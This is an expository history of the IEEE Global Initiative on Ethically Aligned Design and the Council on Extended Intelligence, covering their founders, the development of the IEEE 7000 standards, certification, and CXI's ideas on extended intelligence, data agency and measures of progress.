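# The Council on Extended Intelligence and the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethically Aligned Design

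## How the two bodies began and who ran them

The IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems and the Council on Extended Intelligence (CXI) are AI ethics programmes that grew out of the IEEE, an engineers' organisation. The Global Initiative began in 2016. Its main work is *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD), a book-length set of principles and recommendations for people who build, buy or regulate AI. Its members also proposed the first of the IEEE 7000 series of technical standards. CXI began in 2018 as a joint venture with the MIT Media Lab, an interdisciplinary research laboratory. Its members wanted to change how people talk about AI, who controls personal data and how governments measure progress. Both bodies had John C. Havens as executive director and took human well-being as the purpose of technology. They preferred the term "autonomous and intelligent systems"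 (A/IS) to "artificial intelligence", which they thought vague or misleading.

### IEEE, its Standards Association and Industry Connections

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association with more than 460,000 members in over 190 countries, according to its past president Coughlin (2025) in *Ethics in AI and Humanity's Sustainability*. It runs conferences and journals and develops technical standards through the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA). When Coughlin spoke, 1,144 of these standards were active. A technical standard is a document in which engineers from many companies and institutions agree how a thing should work or how to make it. IEEE's best-known standard is IEEE 802.11, the basis of Wi-Fi. An early committee co-chair of the Global Initiative wrote in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* that IEEE's international reach was a reason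 to join, because most earlier efforts on robot ethics had been national.

The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) set up the Global Initiative under Industry Connections, a programme for groups that want to think a subject through before anyone writes a standard, rather than as a standards committee. According to IEEE SA's *Industry Connections Spotlight*, an activity starts when companies or individuals see a need to work together on a topic and submit a proposal. IEEE SA charters each activity for two years at a time and reviews any request to extend it. According to IEEE SA's *Welcome to the Industry Connections Program*, the group gets meeting support, collaboration tools and help with publication free of charge, and it may produce white papers, guides, workshops, databases and proposals for standards.

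Such a group can only propose a standard. The IEEE SA Standards Board decides whether to authorise a project, a separate working group drafts the text, and the board then decides whether to approve it. Until approval, the project carries a P before its number, as in P7000. The catalogue entry for the IEEE Standards Association's *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD, 2019) therefore classes it as a "Published White Paper" and lists no standard for the group that wrote it. IEEE SA's Board of Governors endorsed the book and offered it to businesses, governments and the public "for consideration and guidance", but the book also carries a notice that its views do not necessarily reflect IEEE's official position. An engineer could take advice from EAD but could not claim that a product complies with it, as a router can comply with the 802.11 standard.

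### The timeline, 2015 to 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2015 | Informal discussions begin at IEEE SA |
| 5 April 2016 | IEEE SA launches the Global Initiative |
| 13 December 2016 | IEEE publishes the first draft of EAD |
| 26–27 October 2017 | OECD conference in Paris, to which Konstantinos Karachalios, head of IEEE SA, makes a submission |
| 12 December 2017 | IEEE publishes the second draft of EAD |
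| 20 December 2017 | A meeting agrees the basis of CXI's mission |
| 22 June 2018 | IEEE SA and the MIT Media Lab launch CXI |
| February 2019 | CXI publishes *The Case for Extended Intelligence* |
| 25 March 2019 | IEEE releases the first edition of EAD |
| 2023 | The Global Initiative's executive committee agrees on a renewed programme |

*Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides by Newman (2017), a senior director at IEEE SA, is the source for the informal stage. When IEEE announced the programme in April 2016, it was called the Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems, and its committees were already expected to supply "potential standardization projects" and language for codes of conduct. Participants first met in person that August, at a European AI conference in The Hague. They did most of the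 remaining work by telephone, on a timetable the Robohub writer called very demanding, and IEEE published their first draft four months after the meeting.

That draft had eight sections and a little over 100 expert contributors. The second, which IEEE released a year later, had thirteen sections and more than 250 contributors, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. IEEE said in a background paper that the aim was to get past both "the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" that surrounded the technology. Each draft asked for input, and the public sent in more than 200 pages of comments on the 2016 draft and more than 300 on the second. Both drafts called their proposals "candidate recommendations", and the first edition dropped the word "candidate".

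CXI's founders gave three accounts of its origin. Joi Ito, then director of the Media Lab, recalled in *Embracing a Future with Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2018) that he met Havens at an Aspen Institute round table on the future of AI. Ito had thought of IEEE as a place where engineers "hammered out practical technical standards", and was surprised to find Havens there arguing for ethics. He wrote that they had soon drafted the beginning of CXI. CXI's *The Case for Extended Intelligence* starts instead with a meeting on 20 December 2017, where a group of thinkers discussed how human intelligence shows itself in an age of fast computers, what principles should govern personal data, and how to measure human progress. In a few hours, they produced CXI's mission statement and the basis of its vision.

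The remaining account is a footnote about three priority areas that the Council on Extended Intelligence (CXI) set out on the website that carries its *A Vision for Responsible Participant Design*. The areas are a new narrative for intelligent technologies, people's control of their digital identity, and better measures of success. According to the footnote, they came from a submission that Karachalios made to a conference on 26–27 October 2017 of the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy whose members are mostly wealthy countries. They closely match the three questions of the December meeting. The accounts do not contradict one another, but the order of events is partly guesswork because Ito gave no date for the Aspen encounter. The footnote is the most telling account because it places CXI's agenda in a written submission by IEEE SA's managing director about two months before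 the meeting that is supposed to have produced it.

The meeting took place eight days after the second draft of EAD came out, so CXI took shape while the Global Initiative was still more than a year away from its definitive text. When IEEE announced CXI in June 2018, it had about 50 members and three projects, one for each priority area. Ito, Karachalios and three other members presented it to the public the following month in a webinar, IEEE Standards Association's *Reversing Reductionism with The Council on Extended Intelligence* (2018). CXI also adopted the Global Initiative's way of consulting people, publishing its report as a request for input with survey questions at the end of each section. 5Rights Foundation's *Council on Extended Intelligence publish The Case for Extended Intelligence* confirms that the report came out in February 2019. 5Rights is the children's digital rights charity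 chaired by Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who helped to write and edit the report.

EAD's first edition was most likely released on 25 March 2019, though sources disagree. CSER's *IEEE Ethically Aligned Design published* (2019), a notice dated 25 March from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, some of whose researchers contributed to the book, reports that IEEE had launched it "today". IEEE Standards Association's *News & Events*, its own press list, settles at least the month, since it places both the launch announcement and several trade-press reports of the release under March. The catalogue gives 31 March. However, IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Initiatives in Autonomous & Intelligent Systems* (2019), slides dated 26 March, announced the release for 10 April, and *IEEE Releases Ethics Guide in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems Design* (2019),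 from the American engineers' society NSPE, also put it in April. The 10 April date may have been reserved for a formal presentation.

### The official relationship

In the first edition of EAD, IEEE describes CXI as "directly inspired by" the work of the Global Initiative and by the Media Lab's work on extended intelligence, the idea that intelligence belongs to networks of people, institutions and machines rather than to a machine alone. The slides of March 2019 repeat this wording. IEEE SA and the Media Lab launched CXI jointly.

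The book lists CXI among works that the Global Initiative had inspired, "independently or through the IEEE Standards Association". The same list includes the 7000 series, a set of online courses, a glossary, a certification programme and AI Commons, a platform for sharing access to AI. The acknowledgements list the Global Initiative's committees and, separately, a smaller number of programmes and projects it inspired, but CXI is in neither list. The slides put CXI under "Engagement in Related A/IS Initiatives", next to a planned consortium of universities. CXI was therefore not part of the Global Initiative. IEEE SA was a parent organisation of both, CXI had a second parent at MIT, and nothing in IEEE's description gave the Global Initiative authority over CXI.

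### The people in common

The two bodies were separate on paper but closely linked by the people involved. CXI's website lists 86 members, up from about 50 at launch. The acknowledgements in EAD's first edition list 41 people as officers, executive committee members or committee chairs of the Global Initiative. Nine people are on both lists.

The people who belonged to both bodies included all three of the Global Initiative's officers: Raja Chatila, a roboticist at the Sorbonne, the chair; Kay Firth-Butterfield, head of AI at the World Economic Forum, the vice chair; and Havens. Three of the fourteen other members of the executive committee also belonged to CXI: Greg Adamson of the University of Melbourne; Karen Bartleson, IEEE's president in 2017; and Eileen Lach, IEEE's former general counsel. The book credits Lach's conviction that engineers had to face ethical questions as a catalyst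 for the whole effort. The last three chaired committees. Katryna Dow, founder of the personal-data company Meeco, chaired the one on personal data; Nicolas Economou, chief executive of the company H5, the one on law; and Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, the one on global coordination.

CXI also included six people from IEEE's management: Karachalios; Stephen Welby, IEEE's executive director and chief operating officer; Don Wright, president of IEEE SA from 2016 to 2018; and three senior directors, Karen McCabe, Clara Neppel and Alpesh Shah. Together with the nine, they make fifteen members from the leadership of IEEE or of the Global Initiative. Fifteen others gave a Media Lab affiliation. Ito would be a sixteenth, but the list gives no title for him; MIT Media Lab's *Council on Extended Intelligence* now shows him as a former director.

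The remaining 55 came mostly from outside both institutions and made CXI look different from an engineering body. They included the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Kate Raworth, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Jonathan Zittrain, two members of the European Parliament, and Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang. Of the Global Initiative's 41 leaders, 32 were not on CXI's list, among them the AI researchers Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi and the roboticist Alan Winfield. The overlap was mostly at the very top. This count of the overlap is a minimum, because the acknowledgements list only the Global Initiative's leaders, and it had more than a thousand participants by 2019.

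### Havens, Karachalios and what came after

Havens had written about technology and well-being for *Mashable* and *The Guardian*, and his books included *Hacking Happiness*, on the value of personal data, and *Heartificial Intelligence*. IEEE.tv's *John C. Havens*, a biography from June 2019, lists him as executive director of both bodies. At the Global Initiative he also co-chaired the committee on personal data with Dow and the committee on well-being with Laura Musikanski. Two of CXI's three projects, on digital identity and on indicators of well-being, covered subjects on which he was already leading committees. For CXI he also co-wrote the report's opening section, on extended intelligence, with Kidron and Andre Uhl, a doctoral student at Harvard.

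Karachalios had a different role in each body. ANSI's *People on the Move* (2012) reports that he joined IEEE SA as managing director in 2012 after 25 years at the European Patent Office. He held no committee post at the Global Initiative, but he spoke for it at its launch and was thanked in the first edition for "leadership and constant support". At CXI he was one of the six people named as its leadership, with Ito, Havens, Uhl, Dow and Tenzin Priyadarshi, who directed the Media Lab's Ethics Initiative. Together with the OECD submission, this makes him closer to a founder of CXI than a patron.

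Both men later moved on to related causes. Stanford HAI's *John C. Havens* records that Havens for a time combined the Global Initiative with a new job in sustainability. He then left his post at the Initiative and became known as its founding executive director. IEEE Standards Association's *John C. Havens* lists him as a director for emerging technologies and head of Planet Positive 2030, a programme whose compendium on sustainable design inspired another family of standards, the IEEE 7800 series. He was still leading that programme when IEEE's *SusTech Talk December 2025* (2025) advertised its year-end meeting. Berkley Center's *John C. Havens* covers EAD, both families of standards and three of his books, but does not mention CXI.

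Karachalios has left the managing director's post and advises IEEE's executive director. According to the biography printed with his *Leadership Strategies for Innovation and Technology*, he also chairs the Resilient Futures Consortium, an alliance whose partners on its first project, about trust in generative AI, included IEEE SA, the OECD and UNESCO. Chatila is now professor emeritus. He discussed the field with Anja Kaspersen, another CXI member, in Carnegie Council's *Beneficial AI*.

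The Global Initiative continues as Global Initiative 2.0, which IEEE still files under the activity number IC16-002. Its executive committee agreed on the renewal in 2023, and the plan in IEEE Standards Association's *The IEEE Global Initiative 2.0 on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* has four main strands. Groups are to explore a further family of standards for generative AI and large language models, write toolkits for particular industries and parts of government, build a community of "AI Safety Champions", and make the existing 7000 series better known. A planned report, "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance", will argue that developers should design for safety from the outset instead of reducing risks afterwards. Safety is more prominent than it was in 2019, and well-being, once in the subtitle of EAD, is not among the stated goals.

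## How the Global Initiative turned ethical principles into engineering standards

The members of the Global Initiative saw the ethical failures of AI largely as failures of working practice. In the 2016 draft of EAD, IEEE listed the faults that its committee on design methods wanted to correct: degree programmes left out ethics, employees lacked the power to raise ethical concerns, teams documented their work poorly, companies used components that nobody could inspect, and no independent organisation reviewed the result. Engineers have long corrected such faults by agreeing on a requirement, writing it down and checking that people meet it. A developer can do little with an instruction to respect human dignity, but can follow an instruction to list everyone a system will affect, consult them and record their answers, and somebody else can then check the work.

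The new standards would let organisations "demonstrate that their products conform to a high level of ethics", according to IEEE Transmitter (2017). IEEE argued in the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* that AI should need certification "in the same way other technical systems require certification before deployment". IEEE-USA argued in 2024 that building products to standards can reduce their risks. At a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Global Standards for a Sustainable Digital Future*, IEEE's Maike Luiken called standards a bridge between academic research and practical use.

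### From public drafts to eight principles

Volunteers wrote EAD in committees, each with its own subject. They took comments on the first draft by email until 6 March 2017 and planned to consider them at a meeting in Austin, Texas, that June. After the second draft, IEEE reviewed the chapters further before dropping the word "candidate" from their recommendations. Reviewers checked whether each chapter was mature, whether the chapters agreed with one another, and whether they fitted IEEE's existing policy statements. They also considered IEEE's need to stay neutral in fields where it might later become active.

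Three committees did not finish in time, so the first edition has no chapter on autonomous weapons, extended reality or artificial general intelligence. In the 2016 draft, the weapons committee had asked technical organisations to accept that meaningful human control of weapons benefits society.

The finished book has three "pillars". The first, universal human values, means that AI should respect human rights, increase well-being, protect the environment and serve everyone rather than one company or nation. The second, political self-determination and data agency, concerns people's control over the data that represents them. The contributors thought this control was necessary for AI to support democracy. The third, technical dependability, means that a system reliably and safely does what its designers intended, and that others can verify this.

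Eight general principles turn the pillars into duties for the people who create and operate AI:

1. **Human rights:** respect, promote and protect internationally recognised rights.
2. **Well-being:** treat an increase in human well-being as a primary measure of success.
3. **Data agency:** let people see their data, share it securely and keep control of their identity.
4. **Effectiveness:** give evidence that the system works and suits its purpose.
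5. **Transparency:** make the basis of any particular decision discoverable.
6. **Accountability:** provide an unambiguous rationale for every decision.
7. **Awareness of misuse:** guard against all potential misuses and risks.
8. **Competence:** specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation needs, and make sure operators have it.

The 2016 draft had only four principles: human rights, responsibility, transparency, and education and awareness of misuse. It framed each as a question, such as how to ensure that AI does not infringe human rights. By 2019 the principles were written as commands. Seven of the eight use "shall", which marks a mandatory requirement in an IEEE standard, and transparency uses the weaker "should". Even so, an engineer could not use most of them as requirements. For example, no test could confirm that a company had guarded against *all* potential misuses.

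The chapters narrow the principles down by setting out an issue, some background and then recommendations. For human rights, the background section begins with the treaties that define those rights, including the conventions on children and on people with disabilities. It concedes that programming rights directly into a machine "may be difficult or impossible", because their meaning depends on context. The contributors therefore proposed to make human rights part of the risk assessment of a system, and to adapt United Nations guidance on how businesses should respect rights. Four recommendations follow:

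- Standards and regulatory bodies should oversee AI so that its use does not infringe rights and people can trace what happened.
- Someone should develop a way to translate legal obligations into technical considerations, with room for different cultures and legal systems.
- AI should always remain subordinate to human judgment and control.
- For the foreseeable future, AI should not have rights equal to human rights.

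These are more specific than the principle, but the first two are tasks for institutions, and a developer with a product to finish would still not know what to do differently. A standard adds a way to measure compliance. The principle of transparency required that decisions "always be discoverable". The committee on general principles then inspired a project, P7001, that became IEEE 7001. According to IEEE's portfolio of AI standards, it sets out "measurable, testable levels of transparency", so that an assessor can determine how far a system complies.

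### The route from idea to standard

A standard starts with a project authorisation request, a form that gives the proposed title, scope and sponsor. The sponsor is a standards committee in one of IEEE's technical societies. If that committee agrees, the request goes to the New Standards Committee (NesCom), which advises the IEEE SA Standards Board on whether to authorise the project.

In a recent example, Andre Uhl, one of CXI's leaders, presented P7019, a proposed standard on AI and Earth law, to the committee of the IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT) in August 2024. The meeting had too few members for a vote, according to the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 69 Meeting Notes 15 August 2024* (2024), so the committee arranged an electronic ballot. Uhl had to get the request to NesCom before a cut-off the next day. He now chairs the project, which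 is under way. NesCom's decisions are brief and formal. In minutes from IEEE (2025), it recommended a series of new projects "until December 2029", and one member stood aside from a decision on AI agents and blockchain.

When the working group finishes its draft, a separate balloting group votes on it and sends comments, which the working group must answer. The draft can go back to the Standards Board only if at least 75 percent of the balloting group returns a vote and at least 75 percent of the votes for or against are in favour.

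Developing a standard can take years. The board authorised P7007, on a shared vocabulary for ethics in robotics, in May 2017 and approved the finished standard in September 2021 (IEEE, 2021). P7012, on machine-readable privacy terms, took almost twice as long. The board authorised it in December 2017 and approved it in November 2025, and IEEE published it on 20 January 2026 (IEEE, 2026).

### What became of the fourteen projects

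The first edition of EAD lists fourteen projects and credits eight of them to committees of the Global Initiative. The table combines a January 2026 copy of IEEE's portfolio with later pages on individual projects, including IEEE's July 2026 list *PARs Under Development* and its page *Standard for Child and Student Data Governance*. The entry on P7006 also draws on the original project form, IEEE's *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent*.

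| Project | Subject | Committee credited in EAD | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7000 | Ethical concerns during system design | Methods for ethical design | Published (7000-2021) |
| 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | General principles | Published (7001-2021) |
| 7002 | Data privacy process | Personal data | Published (7002-2022) |
| 7003 | Algorithmic bias | None | Published (7003-2024) |
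| P7004 | Child and student data | Personal data | In development |
| 7005 | Employers' handling of staff data | Personal data | Published (7005-2021) |
| P7006 | AI agents that manage personal data | Personal data | Not in IEEE's portfolio; authorisation was due to expire at the end of 2021 |
| 7007 | Shared vocabulary for ethical robotics | None | Published (7007-2021) |
| P7008 | Nudging by robots and AI | Affective computing | In development |
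| 7009 | Fail-safe design | None | Published (7009-2024) |
| 7010 | Effects of AI on well-being | Well-being | Published as a recommended practice (7010-2020) |
| P7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | None | In development |
| 7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | None | Published (7012-2025) |
| P7013 | Automated facial analysis | None | Withdrawn by January 2020 |

IEEE has published standards from nine of the fourteen projects, including five of the eight it credits to the Global Initiative. That is a respectable rate for voluntary work on contested subjects, but the stalled projects covered some of the uses of AI that worry people most.

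P7008 concerns "nudges", the open or hidden ways in which a machine can influence what people do or feel. According to IEEE's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2017), the request to authorise the project came from Havens's email address, and the authorisation was to last until the end of 2021. That year, the group was still presenting its ideas about what types of standard it needed. *Nudging Robot Engineers* (2021) describes two of its test cases: software that notices gendered nouns and steers the writer away from stereotypes, and robots that try to enforce mask-wearing and social distancing during the pandemic. The project now has a draft standard that would require organisations to produce documents showing that they had tried to prevent harm, according to IEEE's August 2026 project page, *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for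 Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*.

P7013 failed despite clear demand for it. Officials in Somerville and Oakland had cited the lack of technical standards as a reason to ban facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *IEEE takes on biometric standards for facial recognition to avoid social harms*. But in December 2019, after a long discussion of the group's leadership and prospects, Havens moved to dissolve the group and nobody objected, according to the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *Meeting #13 Minutes* (2019). A month later the project was gone and the committee was trying to start a new group, according to the committee's *IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 14 Notes 16 January 2020* (2020). IEEE published a face recognition standard, IEEE 2945, in 2023, but its summary lists functional, performance and security requirements and does not mention inclusion, which had been in P7013's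 title.

### How IEEE 7000 works

IEEE 7000 was the first project that the Global Initiative inspired, and it is the most general. It applies to the early stages of development, when a team is still deciding what to build. IEEE (2021) offers it to organisations of every size, whatever development method they already use. The process has five parts:

1. **Explore the context.** The team writes a "concept of operations", which describes how the system will work in practice, who will use it and whom it will affect.
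2. **Elicit and rank values.** Managers and engineers ask selected stakeholders which values are at stake, then decide which should take priority.
3. **Derive requirements.** The team turns the chosen values into "ethical value requirements", and turns those into features the system must have.
4. **Design according to risk.** The team works out how the system could still violate a value, and changes the design to make that less likely.
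5. **Keep records.** The documents let a reader trace a feature back to the requirement and the value behind it. Together they support what IEEE (2021) calls a "case for ethics".

*Incorporating Ethical Considerations into the Design Process*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, illustrates the approach with a hospital patient named Quintana. A doctor used a robot with a video screen to tell him he was dying, which distressed his family. IEEE 7000 did not exist at the time, but the article uses the case to show what a design team could have foreseen.

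If the team applied the five parts to this example, the concept of operations would cover the patient and relatives in the room as well as the doctor at the other end of the link. When the team asked these people what mattered to them, they might name dignity and compassion, while the hospital might name speed. If the team ranked compassion above speed for serious news, it could require that a family know in advance when a robot is coming instead of a doctor, and have a say in what the doctor tells the patient through it. The magazine suggests doing this with a simple feature, geofencing, which detects when a device crosses a set boundary. It could alert the family before the robot entered the room. The family could then ask that the robot deliver only minor news, and the system could pass their wishes to the doctor.

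The fourth part would expose a weakness in that solution. Some patients want to hear about their condition directly, and a feature that lets relatives filter the news could prevent that. A team that had consulted patients would probably let them choose first. The records would then show why the alert exists and who chose its settings.

The example also shows the limits of a process standard. Two hospitals could both comply with it but rank the values differently and end up with different robots. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), IEEE 7000 also does not give specific guidance on how to design algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy. Other standards in the series cover some of these values.

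### Certification

The first edition of EAD announced the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which was to develop criteria and marks for transparency, accountability and the reduction of algorithmic bias. EAD's contributors wanted public authorities to take part in certification or control it. The programme became IEEE CertifAIEd, which IEEE runs itself. An organisation submits a system to IEEE-trained assessors, who judge it against ethical criteria, and can earn a certificate and a mark to show customers. IEEE's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)* promotes the mark as a way to "protect, differentiate, and grow product adoption", but does not give the number of certified systems.

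### Who has used the work, and whether it changes anything

EAD most clearly influenced other organizations' guidelines. According to IEEE, the European Commission's expert group on AI named EAD as a major source of inspiration in its draft ethics guidelines. IEEE also wrote that the book had guided policy work at the United Nations and the OECD, and cited an IBM guide for designers as an example of its influence on industry. The claim about the UN and the OECD is IEEE's own and is much less specific than the European citation, because IEEE does not say which policies changed.

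Several standards bodies have adopted IEEE 7000 since the IEEE Standards Board approved it on 16 June 2021 (IEEE, 2021). ISO and IEC adopted it through a fast-track procedure (IEEE, 2021) and issued it in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. BSI's *Systems and software engineering* (2023) made it a British Standard, and Danish Standards' *Systems and software engineering* (2022) made it a Danish one. A NATO catalogue also includes the IEEE (2021) standard. These adoptions give the text authority and make it easier to find, but a national body can adopt an international standard that no company uses.

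Evidence from developers is less encouraging. Vakkuri and other software engineering researchers in Finland studied five companies for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) and found a gap between AI ethics research and the companies' practice. Five companies is a small sample, and the study came out before IEEE had published any of the fourteen standards. It is therefore stronger evidence that principles alone had not reached developers than that standards would also fail to reach them.

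Critics can object that standards, like principles, will fail because nobody has to follow them. A company under pressure to release a product can ignore EAD, skip IEEE 7000 and never apply for a certificate. Companies that do take part may be the ones that were already careful.

IEEE has responded partly by making the standards easier to get. In January 2023, IEEE (2023) announced free access to selected standards on AI ethics and governance, though following them still costs money. Working through buyers is a stronger response. IEEE 3119, published in 2025, sets out a process for governments that buy AI. If a public body writes such requirements into a contract, they bind the supplier even though the standard is voluntary. Regulators can also make requirements binding. IEEE (2019) gave an overview of its AI standards as background for the EU's plan for technology standardisation, but a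 reference in a plan creates no duty to comply.

The series has also kept growing. By July 2026, the SSIT committee had 26 projects of its own in development and five published standards. One of the new projects, P7022, which the Standards Board authorised in March 2026, covers generative and agentic AI in businesses, or systems that produce content or carry out tasks on their own. IEEE's published scope is much closer to an engineer's checklist than the 2019 principles were. It would require organisations to keep evaluation sets, descriptions of their models and logs of what the systems did, and to monitor the systems continuously. It leaves out controls on multi-step autonomous planning, the ability that most clearly separates an AI agent from a chatbot.

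## Why the Council wanted a different account of intelligence, data and progress

A company can follow IEEE 7000 and still depend on collecting as much personal data as possible and growing faster than its rivals. The standard gives engineers a way to weigh values in a product, but it does not change what their employer, its investors or the government count as success. CXI's members thought those ideas of success were the problem, and that better rules for machines would achieve little while people treated intelligence as a property of machines, had no control over the data that described them, and equated growth with progress.

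Much of the reasoning appears in Ito's *Resisting Reduction* (2017), a manifesto published five weeks before the meeting that produced CXI's mission statement. In the version on his website, *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, Ito took the central step in his argument from the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who ranked the ways of intervening in a complex system. In her ranking, adjusting a system's parameters does little, and even changing its rules does much less than changing its goals or the beliefs behind them.

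Suppose a social network earns money by holding people's attention. Its engineers can change a parameter by showing fewer advertisements, and a legislature can change a rule by forbidding one method of tracking. The company still has good reason to look for another method, because its goal is the same.

Ito thought modern economies had too few goals. In nature, cells and organisms exchange many "currencies", such as glucose and oxygen, and no single one replaces the rest. Companies mostly pursue money, and Ito compared companies that grow with no regard for their surroundings to cancer cells. He saw the Singularity, the idea that AI will outgrow and surpass humanity, as part of the same worship of growth.

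This is better as a diagnosis than as a plan. Legislatures know how to change rules, but Ito expected new goals to spread through music, fashion, spirituality and art, and gave no method for spreading them. Laws can also change goals. For instance, if a legislature banned the sale of personal data, companies would have one less reason to collect it.

### What "reductionism" meant

CXI called the underlying mistake "reductionism". The word usually means explaining a complex thing through its simplest parts, but CXI's members used it more broadly, for several ways of letting one part, one group or one number stand for the whole. In the invitation to the July 2018 webinar, IEEE Standards Association applied it to the story of people versus machines, which devalues emotion, spirituality and wisdom. At the launch, Havens used it for the practice of putting function and speed to market ahead of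 society and the environment. In its 2019 report, the Council on Extended Intelligence used it for technology that serves "the narrowest interests of the few communities who conceived them", and again for statistics that hide differences behind an average.

Ito's gravest example was eugenics, which grossly simplified the role of genes in society and helped to fuel the Nazi genocide. But science and government cannot work without simplifying, as Ito accepted. The difficulty is knowing when and how to simplify, as Penguin Random House notes in its description of *Against Reduction*, a book of essays inspired by the manifesto. CXI offered no test for that, although two of its three projects were supposed to produce templates, which simplify by design.

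### Extended intelligence, from 2016 to the 2019 definition

Ito was writing about "extended intelligence" by February 2016, when De Biase (2016) quoted an essay on it in *Intelligenza estesa*. In the longer passage preserved in P2P Foundation's *Extended Intelligence*, Ito described AI as a new part of a network of minds and tools that had always existed. This claim was about where intelligence is found and left open whether the network does any good.

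In *Resisting Reduction*, Ito argued that designers belong to the systems they try to change, and quoted Kevin Slavin, later a CXI member: "You're Not Stuck In Traffic--You Are Traffic." Designers should therefore stop trying to control a system from outside and practise "participant design", in which the system's participants design it. The aim would be flourishing, measured by vigour and health rather than scale or power. When CXI was launched, Wired's *A plea for AI that serves humanity* explained "extended intelligence" as a way to think of AI as a tool for the many.

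CXI's February 2019 report used these ideas to define extended intelligence as "the awareness resulting from values-driven participant design" within and between systems of people, institutions and technology, "while prioritizing human and environmental flourishing".

This account differs greatly from that of the 2016 essay, which treated intelligence as something that networks of people and machines already possess. Intelligence was now an awareness that people gain by designing technology in a particular way and for a particular end. A surveillance agency with a thousand analysts and a powerful computer system is a good example of extended intelligence on the older view, but not on the newer one, because the people it watches had no part in the design and their flourishing is not its purpose.

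The definition is still vague. CXI did not settle whose awareness it meant or how anyone could tell that a project had achieved it. In its note on "awareness", CXI explains only that insight has to come from the people who will use a system. In a second note, it asks designers to reflect the values of everyone in the "participant value chain" but gives no procedure for cases where those values conflict. CXI called this an initial framing and expected to revise it. Ito kept using the older language in an April 2019 article. The passage quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future* (2019) repeats the 2017 manifesto word for word.

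### Disagreements among the members

CXI printed members' comments beside the main text, and some members strongly disagreed with it. Amandeep Gill, who ran the secretariat of a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, called extended intelligence a step forward from AI. But Gill thought it would be a mistake to stop at teams of humans and machines, in which people are "still yoking our intelligence to machines", and warned against using "intelligence" in ways that end up "leaking agency to software". The danger is presumably that people will think a program makes the choices and forget who built and deployed it.

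Alex Pentland of the Media Lab proposed treating an organisation and its AI as one continuous network, with AIs as "capabilities" or "actors" inside it, which was close to what Gill feared. He was also working on a legal framework that would use legally binding contracts to let an AI agent act as a person's fiduciary, bound to serve that person's interests.

Members also disagreed about whether machines could be intelligent. The Brazilian roboticist Edson Prestes wanted to reserve the word "intelligence" for humans and describe machines only as having capabilities. Hruy Tsegaye, founder of the Ethiopian company iCog Labs, thought that artificial general intelligence (a future AI with abilities as broad as a person's) could be intelligent and perhaps conscious.

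The main text follows Prestes, which creates a problem for Ito's original idea. If only humans have intelligence, connecting more machines to a network adds capabilities but does not extend its intelligence as Ito meant it in 2016. Karachalios and Ito left the matter open in an essay that CXI quoted in the report. They imagined an "ambient intelligence" that includes the natural environment, and asked whether machines were sophisticated enough to join it.

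Sara Rendtorff-Smith, a research scientist at the Media Lab, asked a more useful question: if AI is an extension of people, "an extension of whom?" The question applies whichever account of intelligence is right, and it directly raises the issue of who takes part in design.

### The new narrative and the public deliberations

IEEE promised that the first project would produce articles, webinars and a curriculum to introduce organisations to extended intelligence and participatory design. CXI held the webinar, posted interviews with four members, and published the essay and the report's opening chapter, but its website has no curriculum.

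The most practical part of this project was a plan to hold public deliberations with Arizona State University's Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes. Two CXI members at the university, Mahmud Farooque and Katina Michael, were to lead work in twelve cities on the future of the internet. Farooque admitted that earlier exercises of this kind were flawed because experts had chosen the questions and members of the public had joined only to discuss them.

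The pilots would first let citizens help set the questions. This matters because whoever frames a problem rules out some answers. Experts on driverless cars might ask how safe the cars must be, while residents might ask whether the city should spend the money on buses. Farooque's colleagues had already tried this "open framing" in a discussion guide on driverless cars. After the framing stage, citizens would discuss the issue with one another, and organisers would pass their views to researchers and policymakers. The pilots were to supply the questions for larger deliberations in 100 countries during 2019.

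CXI's website has no results from either stage. Even if the deliberations went well, most of the credit would belong to the university, whose project it was.

### Digital identity and the children's code

The second project was meant to produce a data policy template that governments and organisations could adapt to their own countries. CXI instead published an argument for what such a policy should achieve.

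The Council's account of data starts from the "digital twin", the partial copy of a person that builds up as they pay by card, browse the web or take a train. Whoever can combine those records has power over the person they describe. The Council wanted people to be able to see everything an organisation holds about them, limit what it collects, have their data erased and renegotiate the terms of use. It also wanted legislation to uphold these freedoms.

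In the same chapter, CXI called for data to be "enshrined in law as a default public resource". That is hard to square with individual control, since other people can use a public resource and a person in control of their data can refuse. CXI seems to have noticed, because it asked policymakers in its survey whether the two needs conflict. Its members were no closer to agreement:

- Kidron objected to treating data as property and saw the issue as a struggle for autonomy from commercial interests.
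- Pentland favoured ownership rights, though ones that several parties could share.
- Greg Adamson thought organisations should never request some kinds of data, even from people willing to hand them over.
- Paul Nemitz of the European Commission pointed out that EU data protection law binds those who process data but not the makers of the hardware and software they use.

CXI did take one proposal to a regulator, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In 2018 the ICO asked for evidence on its planned Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of standards for online services that children are likely to use. CXI recommended that each child have privacy terms that any service could read automatically. The child or a parent would write the terms, which would record the child's preferences and could attest to the child's stage of development. CXI also urged the ICO to put social measures of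 success ahead of technical or economic ones.

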